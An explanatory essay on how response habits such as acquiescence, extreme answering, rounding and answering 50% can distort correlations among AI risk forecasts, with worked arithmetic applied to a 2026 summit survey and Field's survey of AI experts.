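# Response styles and common method variance in correlations among AI risk forecasts

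## What can make separate answers about AI risk move together?

Surveys about the dangers of artificial intelligence usually ask the same people several questions, such as when they expect machines to match human workers, how likely a catastrophe is and how worried specialists ought to be. Researchers then examine how the answers correlate. People who give an alarming answer to one question often give alarming answers to others. Much of this pattern may reflect opinions that people hold for reasons. But people also differ in how they use a rating scale or a percentage, and such habits can affect every answer a person gives. Psychologists have worried about this problem for about a century, but there are few direct measurements of it in AI forecasts.

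### Two questions and a correlation

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers to a questionnaire that the organisers of a meeting for people who lead work on threats to human survival sent to attendees in February 2026. It covers the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25%. The question did not name AI as the cause, though several of the published comments concern control over AI. Another question asked for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, has a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033.

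A correlation across respondents measures how strongly people's answers to one question are related to their answers to another. To calculate it, researchers express each answer as the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the group's average for that question, multiply each respondent's two numbers, and average the products over all respondents. The result, r, ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other, negative when they tend to be below average on the other, and near zero when there is neither tendency.

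Among the summit respondents, r was −0.25. It is negative because the survey asked for AGI timing as a year, so people who were alarmed on both questions gave an early date and a high percentage. The correlation is weak. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so on the best-fitting straight line, a respondent whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than average would put the risk about 6 points higher. With 59 people, the estimate is also imprecise, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about −0.48 to just above zero. The sample is also narrow because, as a commenter on the survey pointed out, somebody who thinks AGI is very far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader. A narrow spread of answers tends to shrink a correlation, so a broader group might show a stronger one.

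### Outlook, inference and the manner of asking

If the correlation is more than sampling noise, it could come from a shared disposition, a lasting trait or outlook that shapes several beliefs at once. A gloomy person may expect AGI to arrive before anyone is ready for it and also expect it to end badly, without inferring either belief from the other. Other dispositions could weaken the correlation, since someone with great faith in technology might expect AGI early and think it safe.

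People also infer one belief from another. If AGI arrives in 2030, there is less time to learn how to control it than if it arrives in 2060, so a respondent who expects the earlier date and reasons this way will give a higher risk estimate. Some survey items build in this kind of inference. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". To agree, a respondent must believe that AGI is far away and infer from this that it isn't worth worrying about.

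The way questions are asked can also make answers move together. In an invented example, two respondents both think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and they think the same of a second danger. One writes 5% for any such risk and the other writes 20%. The second respondent gives higher answers to both questions, so the answers correlate even though the two people hold the same beliefs. In the summit survey, this habit would have worked in the opposite direction, if it had any effect, because a preference for large numbers produces a high risk and a late date.

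The explanations can in principle be told apart because each predicts a different pattern of answers. If people infer AI risk from their AGI dates, those two answers should be linked, but the inference should not affect their forecasts of nuclear war. General pessimism should affect their nuclear war forecasts too. A habit in how people use percentages should affect any answer given as a percentage, even one about next month's rainfall, and the effect should weaken when the question asks for another kind of answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) judged AI and other dangers in 2022, allows part of that comparison.

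The cause of these correlations matters to anyone who reads clusters of AI opinions as worldviews, as Field does with the two groups of correlated answers in that survey. If people infer one belief from another, a good argument about when AGI will arrive should also change their risk estimates. If a common outlook connects the beliefs, the same argument may change their AGI dates but not their risk estimates. And if the correlation comes from how people use the answer scale, a researcher who treats five matching answers as five signs of a worldview may be counting one response habit five times. Such a mistake can reach governments and AI companies. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) describes how US government strategy documents cite surveys about AI and how companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI draw on them.

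### Separating the trait from the method

A response style is a person's habit of using an answer scale in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the end points of the scale. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, classify response styles as a source of systematic error. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread word, differ from one answer to the next and tend to cancel out over many questions, but a response style does not cancel out because it repeats.

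Common method variance is variation that several answers share because researchers collected them in the same way, rather than because of what the answers measure. Response styles are one source of it. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) also lists the wish to look good, the mood of the day, ambiguous wording and a scale format that many questions share. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings of a question produce substantially different answers in surveys of AI experts. Method variance arises only when people differ in how they react to the method, so a framing that raised everybody's answer by the same amount would leave correlations unchanged.

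*Pseudo Effects*, a study of questionnaires about romantic relationships, shows how little content an item needs to correlate with others. The researchers wrote senseless items such as "My relationship has very good Saturn" and found that the answers were moderately associated with standard measures of satisfaction and commitment. But a happy person may agree with a meaningless statement about the relationship simply because the relationship is good, so the answers may reflect real feeling as well as any habit of agreeing.

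Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to separate the effects of traits and methods on correlations between tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait the tester wants to measure with a method that could also be used to measure something else. Two tests may correlate highly because their traits are similar or because they share a method, and one method alone is not enough to tell which. Separating the two clearly requires several traits and several methods.

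In one of their examples, from 1934, Kelley and Krey had schoolchildren judge one another's character and also scored the same traits from a word-association test. Classmates' judgments of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their judgments of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores. So two different traits measured in the same way correlated far more strongly than one trait measured in two ways. Random error accounts for some of this difference, because the test's courtesy scores had a reliability (agreement with a second, near-identical measurement) of only 0.28. But given that figure and a reliability of 0.82 for the classmates' judgments, two measures of the same trait could still have correlated at about 0.48.

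For AI forecasts, the trait is the belief that the question is meant to measure. Separating belief from method takes some care, because psychologists' list of method biases comes from research with a different aim. Podsakoff and MacKenzie's group count respondents' "implicit theories" as a source of bias. An employee who assumes that charismatic managers are effective will rate a charismatic manager as effective, which misleads a researcher who wants to know about the manager. In a survey of opinion about AI, the respondent's theory that early AGI means danger is what the researcher hopes to find. General negativity is harder to classify. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, list it among the method sources, yet a person who expects most things to go badly really does expect AI to go badly. Campbell and Fiske wrote that the line between trait and method depends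 on the tester's intent. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise their framework, names ambiguous trait–method distinctions among the obstacles to its use. For AI forecasts, it seems best to count outlook and inference as belief and to keep "method" for the effects of how the questions are asked.

### The arithmetic

Take an answer and put it on a standard scale, so that its variance across respondents is 1. Split that variance into a share t that comes from the trait, a share m from the method and a share e from random error, with t + m + e = 1. One respondent's answer is then

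answer = √t × trait + √m × method + √e × error

where trait, method and error are that person's standing on each, again in standard deviations. Now multiply two such answers together and average over respondents. If traits are unrelated to methods, and random errors are unrelated to everything, most of the products average to zero. Two survive:

observed r = √(t₁t₂) × trait correlation + √(m₁m₂) × method correlation

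The subscripts mark the first and second question. The trait correlation is the correlation between the beliefs themselves, which is the one a researcher wants. The method correlation is 1 if the same habit moves both answers in the same way and 0 if the influences of method on the two answers are unrelated. Podsakoff and MacKenzie's group take this formula from Cote and Buckley (1988) and note that it ignores interactions, such as a habit that shows only in people with weak opinions.

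Suppose t is 0.41 and m is 0.24 for both questions, with the remaining 0.35 being random error. These are the averages that Podsakoff and colleagues give in their 2024 review for questionnaires in fields such as marketing and organisational research, and they may not fit AI forecasts. If two beliefs are unrelated but the questions share one method completely, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24, so the observed correlation is 0.24 even though the true one is zero. If the beliefs correlate at 0.50, the first term is 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.205. The observed correlation is then 0.205 if the methods are unrelated and 0.205 + 0.24 = 0.445 if the method is fully shared.

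| True correlation between beliefs | Observed, unrelated methods | Observed, methods correlated at 0.5 | Observed, fully shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.205 | −0.085 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.325 | 0.445 |
| 1.00 | 0.410 | 0.530 | 0.650 |

More than half of the observed correlation of 0.445 comes from the method, yet it is lower than the true correlation of 0.50. Random error does not appear in the formula, but it takes up variance that would otherwise belong to the trait, which pulls the observed correlation towards zero. A shared method usually pushes it up. With these shares and a fully shared method, the two effects cancel when the true correlation is about 0.41. The observed correlation is too high below that value and too low above it. The top row of the table shows that a shared habit can also erase a real negative correlation, which matters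 for questions where the alarming answers are at opposite ends of the scale.

Full sharing is an extreme assumption. When Podsakoff and MacKenzie's group applied the formula to attitude measures, they used an average method correlation of 0.556, with a larger method share (40.7%) and a smaller trait share (29.8%). With these values, two unrelated attitudes have an observed correlation of 0.23, almost the same as in the example above, and two perfectly correlated attitudes have an observed correlation of only 0.52.

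Some psychologists doubt that the inflation deserves so much attention. Lance and co-authors reviewed organisational research and concluded that measurement error almost completely offsets it. This suggests that the typical correlation in that field is about right, but any particular correlation may not be, because the two effects balance only near a certain true value. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* makes a more basic objection. It calls automatic inflation by a shared method an urban legend and favours looking for biases specific to each combination of method and subject. The formula can accommodate this because m may differ from question to question, but it means that 0.24 should not be applied to AI forecasts as if it were a constant.

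The summit survey's observed correlation of −0.25 is compatible with either a strong link between the two beliefs or practically none. Using the borrowed shares again, if the year and the percentage had no method in common, the true correlation would be −0.25 ÷ 0.41, or about −0.61. If instead the method share came entirely from some respondents' wish to sound as worried as their colleagues, which raised their risk estimates and brought their dates forward, the method correlation would be −1. The method would then contribute −0.24 to the observed correlation, and the true correlation would be about −0.02.

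## How do habits of agreeing and of choosing extreme options link agree–disagree items?

The summit survey asked for a year and a percentage. Many other surveys present a statement about AI and ask how strongly people agree with it, usually on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field used this format for the nine statements that produced the two clusters of answers. Such items are easy to write and quick to answer, but the answers can reflect two response styles. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content, and extreme responding is the habit of choosing the end points of a scale.

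### Why people agree with statements

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of research on how people answer questionnaires, attributes much acquiescence to low effort. To answer well, a person has to interpret the statement, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment and choose an option. Most people begin the search by looking for reasons to agree. Someone who is tired or unmotivated may stop before looking for reasons to disagree, and so agree. Someone who makes even less effort may skip the search and agree out of politeness.

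Psychologists have mostly thought that people acquiesce because they are agreeable in every part of life, while sociologists have suggested that respondents defer to researchers of higher social status. Krosnick finds weaker support for these explanations than for low effort. About as many studies failed to find more acquiescence among people of lower status as found it, and its links with personality are modest. The evidence for low effort is that people acquiesce more when a question is difficult, when they are tired and when someone has encouraged them to guess. Contrary to that explanation, however, they do not acquiesce more on topics that matter little to them or when they hold their opinions with little confidence.

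It is hard to say what this implies for AI experts. Their experience with abstract questions should make them less prone to acquiescence, but statements about machines that don't exist yet are difficult to judge. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue aims such as self-preservation whatever their ultimate goals. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of them had probably reached the idea without learning its name, but others may have agreed because the statement seemed plausible on a quick reading.

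Researchers can detect acquiescence by presenting a statement and its opposite, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Answers to the two should have a strong negative correlation, but the average was only −0.22 across more than 40 studies that Krosnick summarises. Random error explains some of this weakness. But in seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. Random error does not easily explain this difference, because mistakes on evenly balanced statements should produce the two kinds of contradiction about equally often.

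People's tendency to agree with statements is fairly stable. Krosnick reports that it correlates with itself at about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, but only 0.35 over four years. It also depends partly on the questions. On the same occasion, people's tendencies to agree with two sets of statements on different subjects correlate at an average of only 0.34. Part of the tendency seems temporary, because people show more similar degrees of acquiescence on two statements when the statements are close together in the questionnaire. A person is therefore likely to show similar acquiescence across nine statements on one topic that are rated together.

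### What a personal shift does to a correlation

Suppose each person has an opinion about a statement, which would put the answer somewhere on the five-point scale, and a personal shift that moves every answer towards agreement by the same amount:

answer = opinion + shift

The covariance of two sets of answers is their correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If people who acquiesce have the same opinions on average as people who don't, the products that mix an opinion with the shift average to zero, like the mixed products in the earlier formula, which leaves

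covariance of answers = covariance of opinions + variance of the shift

In an invented example, answers to each statement have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the shift toward agreement has a standard deviation of 0.4. The shift then adds 0.4²/1.2², or about 0.11, to the correlation between two statements. If the opinions alone contribute 0.30, the observed correlation is 0.41.

The shift has the same positive sign when the statements express opposite views. A person who acquiesces moves towards agreement with "AI is dangerous" and also with "AI is harmless". If opinions alone contribute −0.30, the observed correlation is −0.19. Acquiescence therefore makes statements worded in the same direction look more closely related than the opinions are, and makes opposed statements look less opposed. (The example holds the overall spread of answers at 1.2. If the shift came on top of a spread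 of 1.2, it would widen the spread too, and the two correlations would be 0.37 and −0.17.)

In the earlier formula, acquiescence here has a method share of 0.11 and a method correlation of 1. Its effect changes sign only when a researcher reverses the scoring of one statement, so that a high score means worry on both. Questionnaire designers therefore use reverse-keyed items, which are statements worded so that agreeing with them expresses the opposite view from agreeing with the others.

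### How large the habit is when people judge claims

No study seems to have measured acquiescence in AI experts directly. The closest large body of evidence concerns political rumours. For *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) asked 53 questions about conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts in six surveys in the United States and China between 2016 and 2021. They wrote a negated version of each question and randomly gave each respondent either the original or the negation. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the claim that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share of people who accept a claim should equal the share who reject its denial.

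On all but one of the questions, more people appeared to believe the claim when agreeing meant believing it. Some gaps were small, but others were large enough to change how the result would be reported. In the original wording, 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the negated version. The share who seemed to think that ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly was 24% when agreeing expressed that view and 12% when disagreeing did. Negating a sentence can subtly change its meaning, so Hill and Roberts repeated the analysis with the 35 questions whose two versions were unambiguous opposites, and the pattern remained. They also found acquiescence when respondents gave probabilities instead of choosing between true and false, and when they could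 earn money for accurate answers.

For widely covered fake news stories, the association between belief in a story and the political ideology it favoured was also 45% smaller with the negated wording. In the political surveys, people acquiesced more when a claim suited their side. The simple formula above leaves this out because it assumes that the habit of agreeing is unrelated to opinion. If something similar happens with AI, statements that appeal to one camp could become more correlated than a uniform shift would make them.

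These gaps may be larger than a careful survey of experts would find. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, another team repeated the American experiment in August 2025 with two groups of respondents. The average gap between the wordings was 11.7 percentage points on the online platform that supplied the original sample, close to the 14.7 points in the original data. In a better-managed panel of 3,036 people, it was 4.9 points.

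Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people, but their analysis treated −3105, the code for missing education data, as a real value for 14 respondents. Their January 2025 correction fixed the error and reported that more educated people acquiesced more. The later experiment found no relationship in the better panel, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes the reversed result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in the original panel. This evidence gives no good reason to think that people with postgraduate degrees are either especially prone to acquiescence or immune to it.

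A gap between two wordings measures the average tendency to agree. Turning it into a correlation requires an assumption about how that tendency varies between people. If a fixed share of people agree with everything, and everyone else answers sincerely and accepts any given claim half the time, the gap equals the share who always agree. With a share of 14.7%, answers to two unrelated claims have a covariance of 0.147 × 0.853 × 0.25, or 0.031. Each yes-or-no answer has a variance of about 0.245, so the correlation is 0.13. With a share of 4.9%, it is 0.05. If instead everyone had the same mild tendency to agree, the gap would be just as large, but the tendency would add nothing to the correlation. An effect of around 0.1 on the correlations in an AI survey is therefore plausible, but it could easily be half that or less.

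### Extreme and midpoint answers

When two people agree moderately with a statement, one may mark 4 and the other 5 because the first reserves "strongly agree" for certainties. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, de Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008) studied extreme responding in 12,506 consumers from 26 countries and reported that it varied with respondents' social background and national culture. Most of the experts Field invited had published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that draws researchers from many countries, so the survey may well have included people with both habits.

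This habit stretches answers away from the middle of the scale instead of shifting them all in one direction. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3,

answer = 3 + stretch × distance

where distance is how far from the midpoint the person's opinion would fall if everyone used the scale in the same way. It is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. The stretch differs between people and averages 1.

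Suppose that opinions on two statements are unrelated to each other and to the stretch. The product of the two answers' distances from 3 is then stretch² × distance₁ × distance₂. The average of stretch² is 1 plus the variance of the stretch, and the average of distance₁ × distance₂ is simply the product of the two average distances. To get the covariance, one subtracts the product of the average answers (measured from 3), which is also the product of the two average distances. What remains is

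added covariance = average distance₁ × average distance₂ × variance of the stretch

If most people agree with both statements, those who stretch their answers toward the extremes score further above the midpoint on both, which makes the answers correlate. If average opinion on either statement is at the midpoint, stretching moves as many answers down as up and adds no correlation. The formula applies to unrelated opinions. When opinions are related, stretching also multiplies their covariance, but it multiplies the variances by the same factor, so this effect cancels out in the correlation.

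If two statements each average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the stretch has a standard deviation of 0.4, the added covariance is 1 × 1 × 0.16 and the added correlation is 0.11, the same as in the acquiescence example. This is an approximation, because a real scale stops at 5, which limits how far anyone can stretch. If the researcher reverses the wording of the second statement, most people disagree with it, so its average falls to 2, its average distance becomes −1, and the added correlation becomes −0.11. When the researcher then reverses the scoring to make the statements comparable, the added correlation returns to +0.11.

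Reverse wording helps correct for acquiescence but not for extreme responding. After rescoring, acquiescence adds 0.11 to the correlation between statements worded in the same direction and subtracts 0.11 from the correlation between statements worded in opposite directions, so the errors can offset each other in a balanced set. Extreme responding adds 0.11 in both cases, so its errors don't offset each other. It can also lower the correlation if most people take the worried side on one statement and the unworried side on the other. *Response Styles in Marketing Research*, which examined five response styles among consumers in 11 European Union countries, also found that response styles can bias correlations upward or downward.

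Midpoint responding, the habit of choosing the middle option, pulls answers towards 3, which amounts to a stretch below 1. Differences between people in this habit can produce the same kind of correlation. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, investigated midpoint responding alongside acquiescence and extreme responding in three studies of how long people take to answer. Krosnick describes the neutral option as a "safe" answer that spares people the work of forming a view, but it can also be an honest answer. For example, 22% of Field's experts were neutral on whether some AIs may deserve moral consideration, and many of them may have been undecided.

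### The two clusters of AI opinion

Field built the nine statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk. Claude, a language model, extracted the main objections and counterarguments, and Field turned the leading ones into statements. The results below use ratings that respondents gave before reading a short passage about AI.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Mean (1–5) | Standard deviation | Cluster |
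|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.31 | |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 3.34 | 1.17 | |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 1.18 | |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 1.07 | Tool |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.19 | Tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.32 | Tool |
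| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.39 | 1.03 | Agent |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 1.18 | |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 1.13 | Agent |

Field describes one cluster as a view of AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". All three tool statements express an unworried view, and both agent statements express a worried one. The two clusters therefore also differ in the direction of their wording, and a habit of agreeing would strengthen the correlations within each cluster.

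Extreme responding can have only a small effect on these correlations. The three tool statements have averages close to the midpoint, so a stretch with a standard deviation of 0.4 would change the correlations among them by less than 0.01. It would add about 0.05 to the correlation between the two agent statements. An acquiescent shift of the same size would add 0.10 to 0.14 to every correlation within the clusters.

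Response styles could shift correlations enough to affect which links appear. Field's network links two statements only if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. If opinions alone would produce a correlation of 0.15, response styles that added 0.10 could make it reach the threshold. With 111 respondents, a correlation of 0.25 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.07 to 0.42.

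Taken literally, the threshold of "at least 0.25" also excludes negative correlations, however strong, and the accompanying text describes only positive correlations within each cluster. A network of positive links would split into two clusters even if there were only one disagreement, between people who worry about AI and people who don't. The first group would accept the agent statements and reject the tool statements, the second would do the reverse, and the network would omit the strong negative correlations between the clusters. Two largely unrelated sets of opinions could produce the same picture, as could one disagreement partly hidden by acquiescence.

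If 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 43 + 77 − 100 = 20% must have agreed with both. That is about 22 people, or nearly half of those who thought the risks overstated. If the two answers were unrelated, about 33% would have agreed with both.

Some of these people may have agreed with both statements out of habit, as respondents in other surveys do, but the statements don't really contradict each other. An expert may think the most alarming public claims exaggerate the danger and still want researchers to pay attention to a small risk. The statement about exaggeration also refers to advanced AI, while the one about researchers mentions only catastrophic risks. One respondent told Field that people wrongly expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI when it could come from slow damage to society,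 such as rising inequality. Someone with this view could sincerely agree with both statements.

Acquiescence alone cannot explain the clusters, because it would also correlate the tool statements with the agent statements and merge the whole set into one cluster. If opinions contributed nothing, a correlation of 0.25 would require respondents' shift toward agreement to have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A habit that strong should also correlate the statement about moral patients with the other beliefs, but Field found those correlations to be minimal. Only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time, so no more than 17% can have agreed with every statement.

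Answers to a question in another format give better evidence that the clusters reflect opinion. Field asked when humanity should build AGI and offered four options, from "never" to "as fast as possible", so respondents chose a position instead of agreeing with a statement. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Safety researchers also averaged lower than academics on whether the risks are overstated (1.57 versus 3.27) but higher on whether researchers should be concerned (4.71 versus 3.95), which a general habit of agreeing would not produce.

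Two other results are harder to interpret. Field reports that only 15% of respondents who were familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing the subject may change minds, or people may acquiesce more on unfamiliar subjects, in which case the less familiar group should also have agreed more with the worried statements. Field also takes the small changes in people's answers after they read a five-minute article as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", but a response habit that lasts for months would also keep answers from changing much.

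The correlations between the clusters would do the most to settle the matter. If the statements all measure one disagreement about equally well, opinion raises correlations within the clusters and lowers those between them by the same amount, while acquiescence raises all of them equally. Averaging a typical correlation within the clusters with a typical one between them therefore cancels the effect of opinion and leaves that of acquiescence. In the earlier example, the average of 0.41 and −0.19 is 0.11. Ruling out acquiescence would require negative correlations between the clusters that are about as strong as the positive ones within them.

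No two claims in the survey are exact opposites. The closest pair is the claim that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and the claim that self-preservation drives will emerge. If many more people agreed with both than disagreed with both, and the overall popularity of the two claims didn't fully explain the gap, that would suggest acquiescence. Field has put all the correlation plots in an online repository, so most of this check needs no new survey. With only 111 respondents, though, the check could rule out a large effect more confidently than a contribution of 0.05 or 0.10 to the correlation.

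## Why do percentage answers about unlikely events correlate so easily?

Field's respondents had five options. Surveys usually ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe as a percentage, which offers at least 101 options, but people use far fewer. Some round to the nearest ten, some write 50 when they have no idea, and some avoid writing 0. These habits hardly matter when answers are spread over the whole scale, but when most answers are close to zero, a few respondents with an unusual habit can produce nearly all of the correlation between two questions.

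### Rounding

The best evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Every two years, respondents give the percent chance of events such as living to 75, leaving an inheritance or a US economic depression. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that respondents round and that some round much more than others. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to simplify communication or to convey that they only partly know the answer.

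Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*, extended the analysis to seven waves between 2002 and 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. In any one wave, only 13% to 18% of respondents gave any number that wasn't a multiple of 5, and most of those numbers were between 1 and 4 or between 96 and 99. Another 26% to 34% gave multiples of 10 and nothing finer. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while about 5% did the opposite. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less. People round health ratings too. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89% of health ratings on a scale up to 100 ended in 0 and another 9% in 5.

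To see whether rounding is a personal habit, Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories according to the finest answer each person gave to twelve recurring questions. From one wave to the next, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same category, and 79% to 81% either stayed or moved to a neighbouring one. The researchers call this stability remarkable, but some of it would occur by chance because two of the categories hold about three quarters of the respondents. If people had landed in categories at random in 2004 and 2006, in the proportions observed in those years, about 30% would have stayed put and 71% would have stayed or moved next door. The actual figures were 42% and 80%. The habit is real, but a person's category in one wave is only a loose guide to the next. (A single finer answer is enough to change someone's category, so this measure probably understates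 how stable the habit is.)

A stable rounding habit doesn't necessarily create a correlation. Rounding to the nearest ten produces an error of up to 5 points. If a person's beliefs are spread widely over the scale, they round some answers up and others down, so the errors on two questions are unrelated even though the rounding rule is the same. Rounding then adds only a little noise. Errors spread evenly between −5 and 5 have a variance of 10²/12, or about 8, while the risk estimates in the summit survey have a standard deviation of 24 points, or a variance of 576. Rounding would weaken a correlation there by less than 2%.

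Rounding errors stop cancelling out when everyone's belief is near the end of the scale. In an invented example, all respondents put two unrelated dangers between 1% and 4%. Four fifths of them report 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally often. The remaining fifth round to the nearest ten and report 0 both times. Because these rounders are below average on both questions, the correlation between the answers is 0.50. Someone who rounds to tens but refuses to write 0 would have to write 10 both times, creating an even larger gap in the other direction.

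Nobody seems to have sorted AI forecasters by how they round. The summit survey's median risk estimate was 25%, and respondents in the Health and Retirement Study used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in 5. One median is weak evidence of rounding, but the summit survey's organisers published individual answers, so anybody could count the round numbers.

### Fifty, zero and a hundred

An answer of 50% may mean "I have no idea" rather than express a probability. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated surveys in which surprisingly many people gave a 50% chance to unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some respondents had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and used it in this sense. The excess of 50s appeared when people had to supply their own number and disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options.

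Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people about their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. They also asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether the person didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. When people said they didn't know, their answers were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, all of which should affect a sensible estimate.

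How often people answer 50 depends on the subject. In the Health and Retirement Study, 50 made up 4% of answers about receiving an inheritance in the next ten years, 12% of answers about moving to a nursing home, and 23% of answers about a US depression in the next ten years. It made up 34% of answers about whether the stock market would rise over the next year, but 50 is also a defensible forecast for that question. A question about an AI catastrophe seems more like the depression question than the inheritance question, because it concerns a public event about which people have little personal evidence.

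A better answer format can hide these answers without removing their influence. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to different formats for eighteen questions about health risks. Of the answers typed into an empty box, 31% were 0, 50 or 100. When people clicked on a line from 0% to 100% instead, only 5% of answers were one of those numbers, or 15% after rounding to whole numbers. But average answers did not differ systematically between formats. This fits an earlier conclusion by Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, that people who would write 50 for "no idea" are likely to choose any number when they see a line. Their answers spread over the scale instead of clustering near zero.

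In the experiment, the habit of answering 50 also had an internal consistency of 0.86 across the eighteen questions. This statistic measures how reliably a set of items distinguishes between people, and with so many items it can be high even when any two of them are weakly related. Here it implies an average correlation of about 0.25 between writing 50 on one question and writing it on another. The average correlation is about 0.29 for answers of 0 and about 0.10 for answers of 100. These figures appear to pool all the answer formats. Since the formats produced very different numbers of such answers, the habits may be less consistent within any one format.

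### How a small group creates a correlation

Suppose a share p of respondents gives higher answers than the majority, by an average of gap₁ on one question and gap₂ on another. Within each group, the answers to the two questions are unrelated.

The overall average on the first question is p × gap₁ above the majority's average. The majority is therefore p × gap₁ below the overall average, and the minority is (1 − p) × gap₁ above it. The same is true of the second question. To get the covariance, multiply each group's two distances from the overall averages and weight the products by the size of the group:

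covariance = (1 − p) × p² × gap₁ × gap₂ + p × (1 − p)² × gap₁ × gap₂

This simplifies to

covariance = p(1 − p) × gap₁ × gap₂

The variance of the answers to each question is p(1 − p) × gap² plus the average variance within the groups.

Suppose 90% of respondents judge two unlikely events independently, and their answers for each event average 1% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Most of them write 0 or 1, and a few write 5 or more. The other 10% have no idea and write 50 both times. The two groups' averages differ by 49 points on each question, so the covariance between the answers is 0.1 × 0.9 × 49², or about 216. Variation within the groups adds only 0.9 × 2², or 3.6, to the variance of each question's answers, because only the first group's answers vary. The correlation is 216 ÷ 219.7, or 0.98, although nobody's opinion about one event is related to their opinion about the other.

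A rank correlation, which replaces each answer with its position in the order from lowest to highest, is much lower, at about 0.27. An answer of 50 then counts as one of the highest, and its 49-point distance from the rest no longer matters. This figure assumes that no two members of the majority give the same answer. Ties from rounding raise it somewhat. If half of the majority wrote 0 and the other half wrote 1, the rank correlation would be 0.33.

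If the 10% choose numbers at random between 0 and 100, their average is still 50 and the covariance is still 216. But their answers now vary widely, which raises the total variance to about 303 and lowers the correlation to 0.71. The rank correlation barely changes, at about 0.26. Roughly the same would happen if a survey replaced the empty box with a line and the people with no idea marked it at random points. The heap at 50 would disappear from the data, but most of the false correlation would remain.

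The table shows how much the correlation depends on what the majority believes. In every row, 10% of respondents have no idea and the other 90% answer the two questions independently.

| Majority's average (standard deviation) | Gap to 50 | Correlation if 10% write 50 | Correlation if 10% answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% (24) | 25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10% (10) | 40 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
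| 5% (6) | 45 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 1% (2) | 49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

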